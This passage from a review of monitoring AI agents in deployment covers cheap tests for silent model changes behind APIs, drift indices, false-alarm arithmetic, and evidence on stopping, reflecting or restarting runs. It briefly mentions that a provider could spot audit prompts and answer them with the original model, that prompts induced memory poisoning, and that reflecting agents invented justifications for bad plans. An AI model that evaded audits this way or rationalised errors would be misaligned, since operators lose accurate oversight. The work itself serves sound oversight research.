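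The deletion bug is the clearest case for tracking tool use, because repetition and odd tool choices were among its symptoms. It began only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test that runs a fresh session without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce. Counting repeated tool calls in resumed live sessions might have exposed it sooner, but Anthropic does not say whether it tracked them.

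### Can outsiders detect a silent change of model?

Many operators use a model through a provider's API, so they can't inspect the model, and the provider may replace or alter it without notice. They can check for changes by running a full benchmark repeatedly, but this is expensive. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers average them over several replies from each of two periods and measure how far apart the averages are. They then shuffle the replies between the periods many times and compare the averages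 again. If the averages rarely differ as much after shuffling as they did before, something has probably changed.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The 95% intervals overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the method is clearly cheaper. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

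They then monitored 189 API endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens' text changed but the probabilities didn't, so quality probably wasn't affected.

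*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the text of its replies. This is useful because only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature 0, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie so that it gives only one.

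To check an endpoint, the method sends five such prompts three times each. If two replies to a prompt are exactly equally likely, all three responses match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks. On altered versions of small models, the method had an AUROC of 0.90. In daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

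Both methods detect that the model has changed, but not whether it got better or worse. They are most useful for deciding when to run the full set of test tasks. They would have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026, which were in the software around the model and did not affect the API. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) therefore requires such audits to resist countermeasures. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that audits based only on outputs often have limited robustness.

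### Frameworks that lack evidence from real use

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for teams of agents. It combines 12 measures, each between 0 and 1, in four weighted groups: consistency of responses (30%), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%), and behavioural boundaries such as how often people have to intervene (20%). The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

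Rath's paper reports that drift cut task success from 87% to 51% in a simulation of 847 workflows that involved no real agents. The simulation's settings also supplied the correct answers. The results show what would follow from Rath's assumptions, but they can't establish how often real agents drift or how much harm drift does.

The index can also miss a complete collapse in a single measure. If all the other measures stayed at 1, a collapse in tool use would lower the index to exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, and a collapse in human intervention would lower it only to 0.93. Twenty interactions are also too few for a reliable baseline, since an 80% success rate measured on 20 tasks has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

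Other drift monitors have also been tested mostly under artificial conditions. The monitor in *Recursive Governance* (2026) separated seven drifting agents from ten stable ones without error, but the agents were simulated and the researchers had added the drift. With an earlier method of setting the threshold, the monitor had flagged three of the stable agents, so the result depended on calibration even in simulation. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting requests that push an agent away from its intended behaviour, but it also used synthetic data and did not include a long-term study of real users.

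*QSAF* (Atta, Baig and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "cognitive degradation" for a progressive breakdown in an agent's reasoning, memory and planning. It divides this breakdown into six stages, from a first disturbance to collapse, and proposes seven controls, such as detecting loops and blocking suspicious entries in memory. The evidence comes from more than 400 prompts per model, many of them designed to provoke a failure. For example, Llama 3 went into a loop after being told to keep refining a task until it was perfect and not to stop. Mixtral stored an email address for later use after being told to, and the paper counted this as memory poisoning.

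These tests show that prompts can cause such failures, but not that agents develop them over weeks of ordinary use. Atta and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates for the seven controls, and they acknowledge there is no agreed standard for deciding when an agent has drifted. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a version of the framework as *Introducing Cognitive Degradation Resilience (CDR)* (2025). Its four authors all worked on the original paper, and the article adds no new data.

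## What is gained or lost by acting on an alarm?

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the hosting agent searches the mail for the third time. By then the agent has added up the wrong spreadsheet and decided that the finance department's higher figure includes tax. An operator can respond in several ways, many of which leave this false belief in the agent's context:

| Response | Main cost | What happens to the false belief |
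|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to reflect | A few model calls | It stays unless the agent rejects it |
| Ask for a new plan | A few model calls and more steps | It stays, and the new plan may depend on it |
| Return to an earlier step | The work done since then | It goes if the mistake came after that step |
| Restart the task | A whole new run | It goes, unless a summary carries it over |
| Call a stronger model | A higher price per step | It stays if the new model reads the old conversation |
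| Ask a person | The person's time and a delay | It stays until the person finds it |
| Stop | The result, if the run would have succeeded | It does no more harm, but the task isn't done |

An agent that makes a new plan often keeps its old belief, as Wang and colleagues' failed runs showed. Restarting the agent removes that belief, but the new run may make the same mistake, and probably will if the cause is a mislabelled file.

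### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of wrongly interrupting a sound 80-step run is

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 55\%.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 such runs are going to fail and the monitor catches all of them. It also interrupts about 44 of the 80 sound runs, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct. Each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% to limit wrongful interruptions to 5% of sound runs. Checking every ten steps instead would reduce the share of sound runs interrupted from 55% to 8%, but some alarms would come later.

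Real checks are not independent, because an unusual but sound run may trigger several false alarms. If the same 1% of sound runs caused every false alarm, the monitor would interrupt only 1% of sound runs. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate over whole runs.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit how often a monitor interrupts runs that would have succeeded. The operator records the highest alarm score that each past successful run reached at any step, then sets the threshold so that few of these maximums exceed it. Each run contributes one number, so the method works for runs of any length. With 59 successful runs, setting the threshold at the highest of the 59 maximums gives at least a 95% chance that the monitor will interrupt no more than 5% of future successes, provided that future runs resemble past ones.

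They also combine the scores so far into an estimate of how much more likely those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one. On HotpotQA questions, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, this method caught 78% of failures and wrongly flagged 31% of successes. Treating the original scores as probabilities wrongly flagged 60% of successes. Setting a safe threshold on the original scores reduced wrongly flagged successes to 12%, but caught only 36% of failures.

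### When is it worth stopping a run?

Let $q$ be the chance that a run will fail, given the alarm. Let $C$ be the cost that stopping avoids if the run would have failed, and $V$ the value that stopping loses if it would have succeeded. Stopping is worthwhile when

$$qC > (1-q)V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{V}{V+C}.$$

Suppose a correct answer to a web search is worth $2, finishing the run costs $0.10, and the user checks the answer, so a wrong one does no harm. Stopping a failing run saves $0.10, and stopping a successful one loses $1.90. The operator should therefore stop a run only if its chance of failure is above 95%. In the web-search experiments in *Last Step Matters*, about 68% of runs whose stated confidence was below 80% at the halfway point went on to fail. That is below the 95% threshold, so at these prices the operator should let such runs continue.

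Suppose an agent is about to send a $5,000 payment that nobody can recover if it is wrong. If the agent stops, a person spends $20 worth of time checking and sending the payment. Stopping is worthwhile when the risk of error is above 20/5,020, or about 0.4%. If the agent gets 1% of its payments wrong, a person should check every payment except those the monitor identifies as having a risk below 0.4%.

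Stopping early can save less than it seems to. In one of Sadhuka and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, it reduced token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have lowered it to about 48%. Their best result kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Fu and colleagues lost less by stopping weak solutions because they had other solutions to the same problem.

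### When intervening makes agents worse

A monitor can try to correct a run instead of stopping it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure at each step. When the estimated chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or carried out the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

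The researchers tested both responses with the critic's original scores and with recalibrated ones. The table shows how often each agent succeeded without intervention, and the range of results over the four versions with it:

| Tasks | Model | No intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100) | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% |
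| GAIA (30) | Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 9–15% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 23–31% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 12–17% |
| ALFWorld (202) | Qwen-3-8B | 6% | 7–9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 15% | 13–16% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 15–17% |

No version of the intervention improved any agent's results on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 26 percentage points. Intervening helped a little on ALFWorld's household tasks, where the agents usually failed anyway.

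To explain this, let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$pr - (1-p)d,$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task ALFWorld pilot, it rescued about 12% of Qwen-3-8B's failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes. It should therefore help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time, and this one failed 89% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on any intervention. The 56% is a rough estimate, though, because the pilot contained few successes to spoil.

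Much of the damage came from intervening too early. On HotpotQA, every run that intervention turned from a success into a failure had an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. A single undo could make the agent drop that answer and start an unnecessary search, which then triggered more interventions.

The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded runs, so Vasudev and colleagues conclude that its accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts to correction. More specific feedback raised Qwen-3-8B's HotpotQA score from 50% to 54% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 37% to 25%. In Khan and Khan's small study, neither monitor improved the agent's work on three of the six tasks.

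But the 0.94 comes from only 21 tasks, so the critic may have been much less accurate in use. In one comparison on HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 51% of tasks with the critic and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random. Accuracy matters a great deal, since a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, would have turned MiniMax-M2.1's 26-point loss into a 4-point gain.

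Even predicting failures perfectly would have raised the three agents' HotpotQA scores by only 4–8 points, because undoing an action rescued just 11–18% of failures. Running every task twice and always picking the better result would have raised scores by 7–11 points, which implies that the second attempt succeeded on 23–31% of the tasks the first had failed. In practice, nobody can always pick the better result, but starting again looks more promising than correcting a run partway through.

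### Reflecting during a run

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had more success with interventions during a run. Their method, AUQ, works as follows:

1. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains any doubts.
2. If its confidence reaches a threshold, usually between 80% and 95%, it carries out the action.
3. Otherwise, the model reconsiders the action in three parallel attempts, with instructions to address the doubts. The system chooses the action with the most support, weighted by confidence.
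4. The confidence and doubts stay in the context for later steps.

AUQ raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on 140 ALFWorld tasks, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. Recording doubts without reflecting on them gave only 65.7% and 31.4%. Sampling six actions at each step and taking the most common one gave 69.5% and 37.1%, so extra sampling alone may provide more than half of the gain.

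On ALFWorld, AUQ turned 20 of 51 failures into successes and 5 of 89 successes into failures. By the formula above, it would help any agent that fails more than about 13% of the time, compared with 82% in the other pilot. One likely reason for the difference is that AUQ has the agent reconsider an action before carrying it out, using the agent's specific doubts instead of a general warning. The agent was also far more capable to begin with.

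Reflection can strengthen a false belief as well as remove it. The agent's confidence rose more after reflection in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because the agent sometimes invented a plausible justification for a bad plan. Reflection can also undermine a correct belief. In one run, the agent found the pen it needed, wondered whether the object was a pencil, went to look elsewhere and ran out of steps.

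With the full history available, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% increased success from 87.1% to 92.1% but roughly doubled the number of reflections. The agent then reflected at 77% of its steps, so the alarm did little to identify the steps that needed attention.

*Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) compared three responses to a stretch of low token confidence in a mathematics solution. Qwen3-8B wrote 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The system used 16 of them to set the confidence threshold and chose each final answer by vote. Discarding solutions that fell below the threshold gave 22 correct answers, and rewriting them from the last sentence gave 23. Asking the model to find and fix its mistake gave 25 and used 15% more tokens than discarding.

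Of the solutions the system interrupted, 66% reached the right answer after reflection and 35% after rewriting. Some would have recovered without help, but Zeng and colleagues do not report how many. The overall gain was only three problems, and the experiment covered one model without tools. It also didn't test a fresh start, because rewriting the last sentence kept the rest of the reasoning.

The ten-task pilot in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation* tried simpler instructions. Agents had to vary their searches when a loop warning appeared and open a source when evidence was missing. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 53 of 86 runs (62%) at the same difficulty level without these instructions. At a 62% success rate, eight or more successes out of ten would happen by chance about one time in five.

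In failed runs, the share of tokens spent after the first warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 30% figure comes from a single run. The pilot also didn't measure whether the usable answers were correct, so it can't show whether the instructions helped.

### Starting again

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) restarts a search agent if it finishes with low confidence in its answer, allowing up to ten attempts. The system accepts the first answer whose confidence reaches a threshold, which the researchers set on separate questions. If no answer reaches it, the system returns the most confident one.

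They tried restarting with nothing kept, with a summary of the previous attempt, and with instructions to avoid previous answers. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, with the average number of attempts in brackets:

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, English | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
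| Majority vote of ten | 47.5% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Restart, nothing kept | 52.1% (3.8) | 51.6% (2.3) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Restart with summary | 48.7% (3.3) | 49.2% (2.1) | 40.1% (5.6) | 53.4% (3.7) |
| Restart, old answers ruled out | 54.5% (3.9) | 54.0% (2.4) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Restarting from scratch did about as well as a majority vote over ten attempts, or better, and took far fewer attempts. The low-confidence alarm was therefore useful for deciding which questions to retry.

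Keeping a summary did worse than keeping nothing in all four columns. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary can make an agent overconfident in an earlier wrong answer, which would explain this. Ruling out old answers worked best in three columns but lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score on the Chinese questions by about five points. Its first answers there were right about half the time, so it may have ruled out correct answers more often.

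In one case, gpt-oss-120b had to name a short film about a bullied high-school student. After 71 steps, it gave the wrong film with 82% confidence, below the threshold. A fresh attempt found the right film in about 18 steps and finished with 96% confidence.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues compared restarting with reflection, using two models on their three research benchmarks. In one condition, AUQ made the agent reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80%. In the other, the agent restarted if it finished with confidence below 90%, and had to avoid its previous answers. For a similar total number of steps, including reflections and repeated attempts, restarting was more accurate with both models on all three benchmarks. Additional attempts kept improving the results.

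Restarting used a better signal, because final confidence is much more informative than confidence midway. Li and colleagues also suggest that reflection adds little for search agents, since they already change direction on their own and an interruption may disrupt a recovery. A restart clears the old context too, which seems to help, given the poor results with summaries.

The comparison may understate what reflection can do, because Zhang and colleagues used a 95% threshold for research tasks, not 80%, and applied it to the research plan instead of to every search.

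Restarting also assumes that the failed attempt had no lasting effects. This is true when an agent only reads web pages, but one that has already refunded a customer might refund them again after restarting. Restarting may still suit a coding agent that works in an isolated environment, because an operator can restore its files from a saved copy. Li and colleagues did not compare restarting with reflection on command-line tasks, where confidence midway through an attempt was more informative and reflection might do better.

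If an action can't be undone, the check has to come before it. For the $5,000 payment, even a small chance of error justifies asking a person. That person needs to see the invoice and the payment details, because an agent's summary may repeat the mistake the check is supposed to catch.
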